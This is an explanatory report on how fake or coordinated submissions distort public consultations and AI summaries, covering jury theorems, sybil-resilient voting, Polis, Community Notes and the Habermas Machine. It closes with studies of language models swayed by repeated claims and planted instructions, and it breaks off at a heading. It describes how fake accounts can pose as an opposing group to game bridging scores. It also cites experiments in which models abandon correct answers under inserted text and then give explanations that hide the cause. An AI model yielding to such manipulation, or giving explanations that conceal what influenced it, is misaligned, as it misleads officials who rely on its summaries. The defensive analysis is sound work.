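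If votes are independent and each has a probability p above one half of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of votes grows. If p is below one half, a large majority is almost certainly wrong.

Comments on a proposed rule rarely meet the independence condition, even when nobody organises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. If the local newspaper printed a wrong traffic forecast, hundreds of residents could repeat it without talking to each other.

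Requiring independence only among people who have seen the same evidence does not rescue the theorem, because everyone who relied on the wrong forecast is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the condition that p is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) started from more defensible premises and proved a more modest result, that large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

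### The effective number of voices

The loss from shared opinions depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the average correlation between two people's answers. It is 0 when knowing that one person is right reveals nothing about whether another is, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. A group of n people then carries about as much information as this number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

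This follows from scoring each person 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One person's score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the group's total is the sum of n such variances, plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which comes to np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share who are right. For m independent people, that variance is p(1 − p)/m, and the two are equal when m is the effective number above.

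For the 600 similar letters with ρ = 0.05, the effective number is 600 / (1 + 599 × 0.05) = 600 / 30.95, or about 19. More letters would hardly raise this number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

| ρ | Effective number for 600 letters | Limit for any number of letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | None |
| 0.01 | about 86 | 100 |
| 0.05 | about 19 | 20 |
| 0.25 | about 4 | 4 |
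| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.05, the first 100 letters are worth about 17 independent ones and the next 500 add fewer than three. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise concluded that a set of dependent sources estimating a quantity is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

A little shared influence is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the influence of an opinion leader into a correlation between votes. In a simple model of this kind, each resident adopts the association's answer with probability c and otherwise decides alone, and the association is right as often as anyone else. Two residents' answers are linked only if both follow the association, which happens with probability c², so the correlation ρ equals c². For ρ to reach 0.05, residents need to follow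 the association only about 22% of the time.

Measured correlations can be much higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models label how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached the right majority label about 94% of the time, but the panel did so only 72% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

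Unanimity can therefore mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. They are all wrong on about one question in 20 million if they are independent, but on about one in 67 if the hidden scores that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.5.

An assistant can't apply the formula precisely to a docket. Kohli could measure ρ because the models answered 1,000 questions with known answers. The street consultation has only a few questions and no answer key, so 0.05 is an illustrative guess. The formula also works best when all pairs are about equally correlated, which isn't true of a file that mixes template letters with letters people wrote alone.

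The effective number also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with human labels on three tasks. The panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people when judged by how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when judged by how varied its errors were.

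So an assistant can use the formula to explain why 600 matching letters are weak support for a factual claim, but it shouldn't tell the council that the file contains "19 effective voices". It should also check that it hasn't given the repeated letters too much weight itself, since repetition can sway language models.

### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Peer prediction tries to separate useful agreement from empty agreement without measuring ρ or knowing the right answers. It scores each source by comparing its statements with those of other sources. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, adapted it for AI systems that summarize several web pages. Their method has four steps:

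1. To score one source, a model summarizes the other sources and splits that summary into single claims. The source can't choose the claims that the method uses to judge it.
2. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The source earns credit for agreeing with another source about the same claim, and loses credit for "agreeing" when the method compares their answers to two different claims.
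4. The system drops sources with low average scores and summarizes the rest.

The subtraction in the third step removes the reward for agreement that doesn't depend on the claim. Two sources that contradict everything always agree about the same claim, but their answers to two different claims also always match, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims in a set are true, two accurate sources also always agree about the same claim, but their answers to different claims match only half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

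More generally, the expected score from comparing sources i and j is 2π(1 − π)αᵢαⱼηᵢηⱼ, if the other source is equally reliable on every claim. Here π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often a source addresses a claim, and η is how much more often a source supports true claims than false ones. A source that gives the same answer regardless of the truth has an η of 0, so its expected score is also 0.

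Jiang and colleagues tested peer prediction with four coordinated sources that contradicted every claim, alongside truthful sources and one that tried to manipulate the summarizer. The coordinated sources scored at most 0.0006, while the truthful sources scored about 0.03. When the researchers instead rewarded agreement with the majority, the coordinated sources scored at least 0.93 and the truthful sources scored below zero. The final summaries gave the right answer 74.2% of the time with peer prediction and 9.5% with majority scoring. The tests used a small 2025 model, so the gap might be different with current models.

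Those four sources were easy to detect because they never varied their answers. Suppose someone instead invents a detailed story about the street and has a script write 600 letters that consistently support some claims and deny others. Any two of these letters agree about the same claim and agree much less often across different claims, so they look just like two accurate witnesses. The method's guarantees assume that sources don't copy one another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates break this assumption and suggest removing them first, which brings back the problem of recognising reworded copies.

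Even with the copies removed, the scores can't settle every dispute. If ten letters say that ambulances use the street and one from the ambulance service says they don't, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the service's letter. An analyst can give more weight to sources with good reputations, but most people who write to a town have no track record.

The method also suits factual claims better than preferences. It assumes that every claim is true or false, but "I would rather have a quiet street than a shorter drive" isn't true or false in the way a traffic forecast is. If most residents prefer the shorter drive, people who prefer quiet will keep disagreeing with their peers and score badly, and the system may drop them from the summary as unreliable. A bridging measure, which rates a statement by its support in each opposing group, at least treats disagreement about preferences as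 real.

### Why 600 persuaded people still count as 600

A member of the residents' association could object that 600 people now want the street kept open because the association's e-mail persuaded them. Counting them as 19 would be absurd, the member might say, since voters who heard the same speech still get one vote each.

The objection is correct but compatible with the formula, which measures evidence rather than anyone's right to be counted. Jury theorems concern whether a group reaches the correct decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from respecting people's right to take part. So if 600 real people sign a template, they still count as 600 preferences, and the formula discounts only their shared claim about traffic.

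The correlation can also differ between questions in the same letter. If the template asks the 600 signers to add how often they drive down the street, each answers from their own experience, so the answers may count as nearly 600 independent reports. Their views on the traffic forecast, however, may all come from one paragraph in the e-mail.

People persuaded by a false claim are harder to deal with. If the association wrongly told members that the closure would raise their taxes, some might change their minds once they learned the truth. They oppose the closure for now, so the assistant should count them and tell the council that many gave a mistaken reason.

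### Reporting a range

When the senders may not be real, the assistant can show how the result depends on the answer. Let f be the fraction of the 600 suspect letters that come from real, distinct people who agreed to send them. Of the other 600 letters, 300 support the closure and 300 oppose it. The share of genuine commenters who oppose it is then:

(300 + 600f) / (600 + 600f)

| Genuine fraction f | Genuine opponents | Genuine commenters | Share opposed |
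| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 450 | 750 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 900 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 750 | 1,050 | 71% |
| 1 | 900 | 1,200 | 75% |

The assistant could write, "Between 50% and 75% of commenters oppose the closure, depending on how many of 600 similar letters are genuine." It can add that opposition is two thirds if half of the letters are genuine. The midpoint, 62.5%, would be right only if exactly a third of the suspect letters were genuine, so it isn't a best guess.

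The range also shows that supporters of the closure aren't a majority of the people who wrote, whatever f is. The council can rely on that before the clerk makes any calls, as long as the other 600 letters are genuine.

Phoning a random sample of the letter writers narrows the range. If 18 of 30 people confirm their letters, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.41 to 0.77, which puts opposition between 64% and 72%. If all 30 confirm, f is probably above 0.9 and opposition is between 74% and 75%. These ranges apply only if the clerk reaches everyone in the sample. If some people don't answer, the assistant should calculate the range twice, first counting all of them as genuine and then none.

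Suspect letters on the other side widen the range. Suppose 100 of the 300 letters supporting the closure also look alike. Opposition is lowest, at 50%, if the assistant removes the 600 suspect opposing letters and keeps the 100 suspect supporting ones. It is highest, at 82% (900 of 1,100), if the assistant does the reverse. An assistant that always removed both blocs or kept both would miss this upper limit.

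### How large a majority can survive the fakes

Often nobody can point to a particular bloc, but someone can estimate how many of the votes might be fake. Suppose that up to a share s of all votes are fake, and that one side has a share v. In the worst case for that side, all the fakes support it. It then has v − s genuine votes out of 1 − s, and it has a genuine majority only if v − s is more than half of 1 − s. Rearranging gives:

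v > (1 + s) / 2

If up to 10% of votes may be fake, a side needs more than 55% of all votes to be sure of a majority among the genuine ones. If up to 20% may be fake, it needs more than 60%. If half the street letters may be fake, the opponents need more than 75%. They have exactly 75%, so a tie among the genuine letters is still possible.

A very lopsided count can still show what most genuine participants think, even when many entries are fake. In the Washington State sign-ins on the income tax, about 100,000 entries opposed the bill and fewer than 10,000 didn't. Opponents would still be a majority of the genuine entries unless more than about 80% of all entries were fake. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, where roughly 80% of the comments were fake, a side would have needed about 90% of all comments to be sure of a majority among the genuine ones.

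The same threshold appears in research on voting with "sybils", the technical term for fake or duplicate voters. In *Reality-aware Sybil-Resilient Voting*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2018) propose that changing the status quo should require a simple majority plus half the share of fakes (s), which is (1 + s)/2. They prove that under this rule, fakes can't force a change that most genuine voters oppose.

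The rule should also let genuine voters make a change when they want one, which the researchers call liveness. If a share s of the voters are fake and all of them oppose the change, its support is at most 1 − s, which exceeds the required (1 + s)/2 only if s is below one third. Above that, the fakes can block any change, even one that every genuine voter wants. At 10% fakes the requirement is moderate, since a change needs support from about 61% of genuine voters.

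The status quo serves as the default because rules without a default do badly. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019), a later paper on the same rule, describes an earlier result by Conitzer and colleagues. In their model, which has no default, any rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake voters must choose an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise pick a winner at random.

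But this default favours anyone who wants nothing to change. In the street example, the street is currently open, and all 600 suspect letters oppose closing it. If the shopkeeper sent them, the rule would let them block a closure that other people may want. Its protection against forced changes wouldn't help, because the shopkeeper wants the street to stay open. An assistant writing a summary doesn't need a default. It can apply the threshold to both sides and, if neither passes, report that it can't tell which side has a genuine majority.

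The threshold also requires a believable upper limit for s. The 2019 paper suggests sampling voters at random and checking whether each is genuine, for example by looking at their social media profiles. That check is weaker now that software can write a convincing profile, so phone calls would be better. The proof assumes that every genuine voter takes part.

### The people who didn't write

That last assumption fails in almost every public consultation. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where some genuine voters stay silent. A rule can guarantee both safety and liveness only if 3σ + 2μ is less than 1, where σ is the share of fakes and μ the share of silent genuine voters, both out of all voters, including the silent ones. With 20% fakes and 20% silent, the sum is exactly 1, so the guarantee fails, but 10% fakes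 and 30% silent give 0.9, which meets the condition.

Even with no fakes, the guarantee fails once half the voters are silent, because the silent half might all disagree with the half who voted. Turnout is often far below half. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

The condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 if the people who take part are a random selection of genuine voters. In a large population without fakes, even a low turnout is then enough. But people choose whether to comment on a street closure, so even after every fake is removed, the commenters may be very different from the town as a whole.

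Suppose the town has 10,000 adults and all 1,200 letters are genuine. The 900 opponents are 9% of the adults and the 300 supporters are 3%. From the letters alone, we can tell only that between 9% and 97% of adults oppose the closure. A survey of 300 randomly chosen residents would estimate the share to within about six percentage points if nearly all of them answered.

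## Agreement across opposing groups on deliberation platforms

Even an accurate count of supporters and opponents doesn't show what the two sides agree on. People who disagree about closing the street may all want a safer crossing outside the primary school, and the council could build one whether or not it closes the street. Some deliberation platforms look for this kind of agreement using a bridging measure, which scores a statement by its support in each opposing group. The score barely changes when fake accounts all join one side, but it can change a lot if some pose as members of the other.

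### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an open-source platform on which an organiser poses a question and participants answer with short statements. Other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement, but they can't reply to it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, and fills the remaining gaps with each statement's average vote.
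2. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
4. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, using (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), and multiplies the estimates for all the groups.

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keeps a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Multiplying the groups' estimates makes this a bridging measure, because rejection by one group lowers the score no matter how much the other groups like the statement.

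In Taiwan in 2015, organisers used Polis to host a discussion of whether and how Uber should operate. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider mix of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after the software dropped those who had cast too few votes. These participants split into one group for Uber and one against it, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for passengers.

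Polis finds this agreement without analyzing the text of the statements, which is why it worked in Chinese without any changes. Connor (2026) objects in *Computing consensus* that the result is a pattern in the votes, while most people think of consensus as something a group reaches by talking. A Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial for this reason. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that the "consensus" statements had no substantive connection to one another. An assistant describing the result can accurately write "both groups voted for liability insurance", but "participants reached consensus on liability insurance" suggests a discussion that never took place.

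### Faking the other side

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 voters, and 80 voters in A and 20 in B agree with a statement. Someone then adds 100 fake accounts that also agree with it.

| Who votes | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Polis score | Plain share who agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine voters only | 81/102 = 0.79 | 21/102 = 0.21 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 100 fakes join A | 181/202 = 0.90 | 21/102 = 0.21 | 0.18 | 67% |
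| 100 fakes join B | 81/102 = 0.79 | 121/202 = 0.60 | 0.48 | 67% |

Which group the fakes join makes no difference to a plain count, but it does affect the Polis score. Adding fakes to A barely raises the score, and even a million would leave it below 0.21, because A's estimate can't exceed 1. Adding them to B triples the score to 0.48, which makes the statement look like one that 70% of each group supports.

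To join B, the accounts have to vote as B's members do on everything except the target statement. Polis can make this easy, because organisers can show participants a map of the groups and the statements that set each group apart. The attacker still can't be certain which group the accounts will end up in, because the software redraws the groups as votes come in.

Small groups are easier to take over. If group B had only 20 voters, four of whom agreed, 20 fakes would raise its estimate from 0.23 to 0.60. Reaching 0.60 in the larger group took 100 fakes.

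Blocking a popular statement can be easier than promoting an unpopular one. A statement supported by 80 of the 100 people in each group scores 0.63. If 100 fake accounts join group B and disagree, the score falls to 0.32. If they instead vote so differently from everyone else that the software treats them as a third group, that group's estimate is 1/102 and the score falls to 0.006. In either case, the overall share of participants who support the statement would fall only from 80% to 53%. Because the score multiplies the groups' estimates, every group has something close to a veto, including one made up entirely of fake accounts. However, an organiser who looked at the map might well notice 100 accounts voting the same way.

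So a bridging measure protects against one side inflating its own numbers, as most of the floods in public dockets have done, but it offers little protection once the attacker learns to imitate opponents. It also can't replace a count. If the 900 opponents of the street closure and the 300 supporters were all real and formed two groups, the measure would give both groups the same weight. That helps the council find common ground but doesn't show how many residents object.

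### Evidence from Community Notes

The social network X has used a bridging measure at a much larger scale since 2022. Users propose notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X models the rating that user u gives note n as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user tends to be, and fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale that mostly tracks political orientation. The last term accounts for praise from people who share the note's outlook, so iₙ reflects how helpful people find the note regardless of their side. A note generally needs an iₙ above 0.40 before X will show it to everyone.

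In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether fake accounts could take up positions on both sides of that scale. They gave 100 accounts different target positions and had each one rate 100 existing notes as a person in that position would. A small model predicted those ratings from the notes' text. The accounts ended up spread across most of the scale. The researchers then calculated how many ratings from well-placed accounts would push each recent note over the threshold. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten such ratings.

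X requires raters to verify a phone number, and a cheap phone plan costs about $3 a month. With a few cents of labour per rating, ten ratings from separate accounts would cost about $30.50.

These figures apply to the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, so an attacker who reused the ten accounts would run a growing risk of detection. As a result of the study, X added a defence that asks a random sample of users to rate each note, and holds the note back if including everyone else's ratings changes the score too much. An attacker whose accounts each have a 1% chance of selection needs about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so independent tests of the new defence would be useful.

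Hostile raters can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters always marked down notes they thought were helpful, the algorithm approved no helpful notes, even though these raters acted independently. Below that level, a filter removed most of them for disagreeing with the consensus, but above it they shifted the consensus itself. In the more realistic simulations, the algorithm held back over 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest, so part of the weakness comes from the algorithm.

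### The Habermas Machine

The town's 1,200 letters contain no votes on shared statements, so an assistant can't calculate a Polis score from them. It could instead try to predict how each writer would vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that does this for small groups. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

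About five people each write a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

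To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement, but they weren't professionals. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

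The process also changed people's views and left groups less divided. The gap between the share of a group on the larger side of a question and the share on the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't change. Views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight (0.36) than the minority's average share of the group (29%).

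The same team repeated the study with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and got similar results. That makes it less likely that the first result depended on who signs up for online studies, but a replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

Critics have mostly questioned what the agreement is worth. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents, so the system may only have found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants trusted the statements partly because they thought a machine was objective, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. If so, some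 of the 56% reflects the machine's reputation and not its writing. Participants knew that an algorithm was involved, but people outside the groups also judged its statements clearer and more informative, which suggests that reputation isn't the whole explanation.

The design also has almost no defence against fake participants, which none of these objections addresses. Its election rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that several nearly identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular one win. This property doesn't apply to nearly identical voters, who still get one ballot each. If three of five residents support the street closure and one of the two opponents adds two sockpuppets, the opponents hold four of the seven ballots. Each sockpuppet has to write only one convincing paragraph, whereas a fake account on Polis has to imitate a group across many votes.

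In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system assumes people sincerely report their views. They call for red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate the system. The danger of prompt injection, where a participant plants instructions for the model in an opinion, is separate. To include 1,000 residents, they propose that the system find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten people, combine the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results.

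Assigning seats at random prevents an attacker from concentrating fake accounts where they would have the most effect, as X's random sample of raters does. If 100 of the 1,000 participants are fake and seats are random, each table of ten has one fake on average, who can do little against nine real people. If participants can choose their tables, the same 100 fakes can take six of the ten seats at 16 tables and write those tables' statements.

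### Summarizing hundreds of opinions

Most requests to an assistant are simpler than mediation, since the user wants a summary of opinions that people have already written. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports the largest test of such summaries, with 7,500 people in the United States. For each of ten questions on topics such as tipping and tariffs, 300 people wrote an opinion. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well a model's summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it was fit for policymakers to use.

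The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, then used it to score 18 language models. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The scores are still rough, and the 18 models' averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1.

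Scores rose as the researchers increased the input from 10 opinions to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300. The first hundred or so opinions seem to have been enough for the models to capture the main views. But an average score doesn't reliably show whether a summary includes rare points. If a summary of the 1,200 street letters left out the ambulance route, the average could fall by less than a thousandth, because only one writer would feel unrepresented.

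In the study, models represented minority views less well under both definitions of a minority. When the researchers defined it by whether people thought their opinion differed from most Americans', the gap in scores was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When they used software to find unusual opinions, most models still represented those less well, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

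The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Some participants felt alone in holding quite common opinions, while others didn't know that theirs were rare. One person in the second group thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. To protect minority views, an assistant therefore can't rely on writers to identify themselves as holding them. It also can't rely on how common a view is in the file, because a flood of fake letters changes the proportions. If 60 of 600 genuine letters raise a concern, that is 10%, but adding 600 fake letters about something else would reduce it to 5%.

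In Consult, the UK government's tool for analysing public consultations, a language model proposes themes for the responses to each question, officials check the themes, and the model then sorts every response into them. The Scottish Government was the first to use it live, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The UK government reported in May 2025 that the results were close to those of officials who did the same work. This is good evidence that the tool can save officials time, but such a comparison can't reveal fake responses. If Consult and the officials both file 600 invented letters under "wants the street open", their results match, but the council still gets the wrong count.

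### What the tests assume about identity

These designs all count each submission, account or ballot as one person, which was mostly a safe assumption in the research studies.

| Design | Whose input the evidence comes from | What a fake participant would need to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polis in the Uber debate | Volunteers, many of them invited or recruited by advertisement | Vote like the opposing group |
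| Community Notes | X accounts with a verified phone number, and simulated raters | Build a rating history on each side |
| Habermas Machine | People recruited through a research website or by stratified random selection | Write one more opinion |
| Opinion summaries | People recruited through Prolific, a research website | Write one more opinion |
| Consult | Anyone who answered a public consultation | Send one more response |

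People who sign up for a study have little reason to open a second account to sway a statement about the voting age that no government will act on. The 56% preference for the Habermas Machine and the scores for opinion summaries therefore show only how these methods work on sincere input. The results may not carry over to an open comment box, where a property developer with money at stake in the street closure has a strong reason to open extra accounts.

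Even perfect identity checks would not stop all manipulation. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shareholder poll in which nobody could have a second account. Before voting, each shareholder saw a short list of other people's reasons, which the software ranked by endorsements and by the links that shareholders drew between reasons. A coordinated group could still manipulate those links until the lists covered far fewer of the available reasons. Giving more weight to links that more people had drawn made the attack less effective. The simulated shareholders were software agents following simple rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people, but the basic problem would. Verified members of the residents' association could also pose as the other side on Polis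 by voting dishonestly.

### Identity checks and proof of personhood

The case for checking identity is that it removes the problem of sockpuppets, which the other methods only reduce. If every account belongs to a different person, nobody has to guess which of 600 similar letters are genuine or estimate the maximum number of fakes before applying a voting threshold.

Some identity checks cost an attacker more than others. Polis can accept a social media login, which costs almost nothing to fake. If phone verification costs $3 a month per account, the 100 fake members of group B would cost $300 a month. That might deter the shopkeeper, but not the broadband industry, which spent $4.2 million on its campaign in 2017. Matching people against an official register or an identity document is much harder to cheat, and a register can also confirm that someone lives in the town.

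Selvam and colleagues note that stricter account verification would also exclude some legitimate contributors. Some residents have no passport or smartphone, and others will give up when a form asks for one. If the 600 genuine letters split evenly and the check put off 100 of the opponents but none of the supporters, support for the closure among genuine writers would rise from 50% to 60%. Using AI in the process may put off others, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation.

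The other drawback is the loss of anonymity. A tenant may not want to criticise a plan that the landlord supports, and an employee may know something damaging about an employer. Even if the town never publishes names, it has to store them, and a leak or a court order could expose them. The danger is greater for national politics, and greatest in countries that punish critics.

Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this trade-off by showing that someone is a distinct human without showing who they are. An issuer checks each person once, for example by examining an identity document or, as the company World does, by scanning their irises. The issuer then gives the person a digital credential that produces a different code for each consultation. If the person tries to comment a second time in the same consultation, the credential produces the same code, so the website can reject the attempt.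 Nobody can use the codes to link a person's comments across consultations.

Such a system would have stopped nearly all the known fakes in the 2017 net neutrality docket, because the people who submitted comments under invented names or names from a stolen database would have had no credentials for them. It wouldn't stop people from selling or lending their own credentials. The marketing firms that offered cheap films in exchange for contact details could have asked for a credential instead. A credential that proves only that someone is human also doesn't show that they live in the town, and people have to trust the issuer with the original scan or document.

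The town's comment box can stay open and anonymous for facts and arguments, because a claim about the ambulance route is worth checking whoever sent it. Only the head count requires each participant to be a distinct person. For that, the council could mail single-use codes to 1,000 randomly chosen adults and ask them to vote on statements drawn from the comments. An attacker couldn't add voters without obtaining other people's codes. The result wouldn't depend on who felt strongly enough to comment, although it would still depend on who responded.

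## How language models are swayed by repetition and planted instructions

Even if the council uses mailed codes to count people, someone still has to read the open comments for facts and arguments. Suppose the clerk pastes all 1,200 letters into an assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant may read the same claim about traffic 600 times, along with an instruction that somebody planted for it. Experiments show that repetition and planted instructions can each change a language model's answer. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their percentages are a poor guide to the best assistants of late 2026, but they suggest safer ways to process the letters.

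### One claim, printed twice

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The researchers wrote tables of facts about invented people, buildings and organisations, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. In each trial, a model saw two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose an answer. The researchers measured how much naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer, and they showed every pair of tables in both orders.

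When each side had one table, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The researchers then set one government table against social media users in three ways, and measured how far the average preference moved from the one-against-one result.

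| What the model saw against one government table | Change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that named both users as its source | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

The models kept their preference for the government when shown the control, a single table naming both users. This table contains the same facts and the same two supporters as the pair of tables, so a model that was weighing supporters should have treated them alike. Printing one user's table twice adds no evidence, but it made all 13 models favour the social media version. Pasting 600 copies of a letter may therefore affect an assistant in a way that the note "600 people signed this letter" would not, although the experiment tested no more than two copies.

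The researchers instructed the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, especially when both copies came from the same user, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as the original did without repetition, even when one of the tables appeared twice. This goal made up 80% of the training score, and the other 20% rewarded the copy for matching the original on ordinary prompts, so that it wouldn't lose its preferences between sources. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government table was paired with one with no named source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. It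 had trained only on newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

A town clerk can't retrain a commercial assistant, and the researchers concede that simply removing duplicates would have worked in their experiment. They caution that real documents rarely repeat each other so neatly, and that deduplication should account for who said what. Merging the copies while keeping every name, as the single table did, meets the second concern.

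The experiment also made models choose between contradictory facts, though nothing in the tables showed which was true. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the facts most of the time. An assistant doesn't have to choose, so if it finds two contradictory letters about the ambulance route, it should report the contradiction.

### Bare claims and named speakers

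Repeated claims in a docket usually come with names attached, so it matters whether the names or the words sway a model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested the two separately. Six open-weight models answered questions from seven collections, read some inserted text and then answered again. In the main tests, the inserted text gave the same wrong answer six times, and only the supposed speakers changed. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

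| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders to review the question | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer in chatty remarks from named people | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on having a speaker. Rewording each of the six lines made almost no difference, and 65.9% of correct answers were still abandoned. So removing duplicates wouldn't protect an assistant from reworded letters.

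Hu and Qu also tested two of the models with different numbers of lines. A single unattributed line made the models abandon 91.6% of their correct answers, while six identical lines made them abandon 74.7%. The share was 51.3% with a single named speaker and rose to 62.7% with six different speakers, as one would expect if the models gave some weight to the number of speakers.

This seems to conflict with the table experiment, in which a second copy mattered a great deal, but the tasks were different. The model in the table experiment had to choose between two texts with nothing else to go on, whereas here it had already given its own answer, and one flat statement was usually enough to make it abandon that answer. An assistant may therefore still accept a claim even if 599 of its 600 copies are gone.

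Credentials are another weakness, since a script can easily sign a letter "Professor of Transport Engineering". Asking the assistant how sure it is wouldn't reveal that it had been swayed. After switching to a wrong answer, the models gave it an average probability of 92%, and when the researchers asked for reasons, the explanations usually discussed the question without mentioning the inserted text.

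All six models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. Within one family, the larger models were more susceptible, so size alone may not solve the problem. Neither this experiment nor the one with tables tested a leading model from 2026, and those models could have much lower rates.

### Panels of models that agree too much

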